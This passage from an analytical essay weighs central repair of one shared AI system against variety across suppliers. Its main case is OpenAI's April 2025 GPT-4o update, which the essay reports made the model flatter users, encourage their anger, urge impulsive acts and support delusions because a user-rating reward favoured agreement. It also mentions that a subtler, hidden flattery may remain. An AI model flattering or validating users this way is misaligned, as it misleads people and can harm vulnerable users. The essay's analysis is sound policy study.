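Central repair had a public test in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that users'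 ratings sometimes favoured agreement.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before release. Its automated tests gave good results, and its safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company relied on the users' approval and released the update.

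The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that some were about the model supporting users' delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

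The fault therefore lasted about five days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. None of them had to install anything to get the repair. But central control is also why so many people had the fault, since the faulty update reached them the same way.

The rollback only returned flattery to its ordinary level, which Cheng and colleagues found to be high across developers. Reducing that level took longer. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on OpenAI's next major model, quotes the company's early figures from August 2025, which showed flattery down 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. It also warns that training against flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

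OpenAI could also repair a slower, less conspicuous problem for everyone, but it first had to decide to measure it. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped, and OpenAI created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

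### Why slow neglect may go unrepaired

The April fault was sudden, so users could compare the new model with the one they had used earlier that week, and OpenAI had a better version ready to restore. If a model has always written useless rejection letters, users have no better earlier version to compare it with, and its developer has none to restore.

Flattery was also easy to see, because anyone could find it in their own conversations and post an example. But a rejected applicant sees one letter from each employer and can't tell whether another model would have written a better one, and the employer may never read the letters.

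GPT-4o's sycophancy also embarrassed OpenAI. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a note on OpenAI's first statement, Willison (2025) mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the fault. The complaints came from OpenAI's customers, who could compare its model unfavourably with others. The people who suffer from poor letters aren't customers, and if every supplier's letters are equally poor, no supplier stands out. If the update had made ChatGPT less fair to users' absent relatives without making it gush, OpenAI might have received few complaints and kept the update.

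### Detection, speed, cost and motive

Variety makes a fault easier to detect only if somebody compares the systems on the quality it affects. OpenAI's trial ran old and new versions side by side, the comparison that variety is supposed to provide, but did not detect the flattery because it measured users' approval. With a single shared system, inspectors have only one thing to examine, but they need the supplier's permission or a legal power to do so, and they may have nothing to compare it with.

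Once the supplier has found a fault and decided to act, central repair is much faster. With 20 suppliers, each has to make its own repair or lose its customers to one that has. But variety exposes fewer people to a fault before anyone finds it, which matters when a repair can't undo the harm. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o, for example, didn't help a user who had already acted on the newer version's bad advice.

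Central repair is cheaper too, because a shared supplier pays the fixed cost of an improvement once, while 20 separate suppliers would each pay it. Customers of separate suppliers also pay for the duplicated work of running them.

A supplier has little reason to fix something that customers don't reward, whether it is one of many or dominates the market. A dominant supplier has less to fear from rivals, but journalists and regulators can more easily hold it responsible, and one agreement with it can change the letters sent by every employer it serves.

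Variety is therefore better protection against faults that nobody can foresee, especially if the harm is permanent or grows faster than the number of failures, and if people can turn to a system that still works. Central repair is better when someone can define the fault and test for it, one correction works for every customer, and the repair isn't urgent. It suits log injection in AI-written code, since the mistake is known and a program can check for it. It would also suit rejection letters, except that nobody has both a reason and the power to order the repair.

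### Independent systems as a comparison

Variety and central repair can work together. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) recommended that, for computer security, everyone run the same software but with automatic changes that make the copies differ. Commonly, each computer arranges the program's memory differently, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Users see no difference between the copies, so this kind of variety would not reveal a quality neglected in all of them.

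To detect neglect, a market needs a few systems that could produce visibly different results, but they don't have to make real decisions. A comparison system could write letters for a few hundred of the shared system's cases each month, and former job seekers could rate both sets blind, as in the test proposed earlier. If the comparison letters were better, the shared supplier could adopt whatever improved them and send the change to every employer at once. Employers would keep most of the savings from sharing, because the comparison systems would handle only a small sample.

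These systems would need different base models, different training data and, above all, different rewards. Paying one or two developers for useful letters would be much cheaper than collecting enough systems for one to write them by accident, and a few human recruiters could show what was possible without AI. The systems should stay outside the shared supplier's updates. Otherwise an update like the one in April 2025 would change them along with the systems they are compared with.

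The shared supplier is unlikely to pay for evidence against its own product, so a regulator or employers acting together would have to fund it. They could also give the supplier a reason to improve the product by requiring it to match the best comparison system within a fixed time. The supplier would then benefit from poor comparison systems, so somebody else should choose them.
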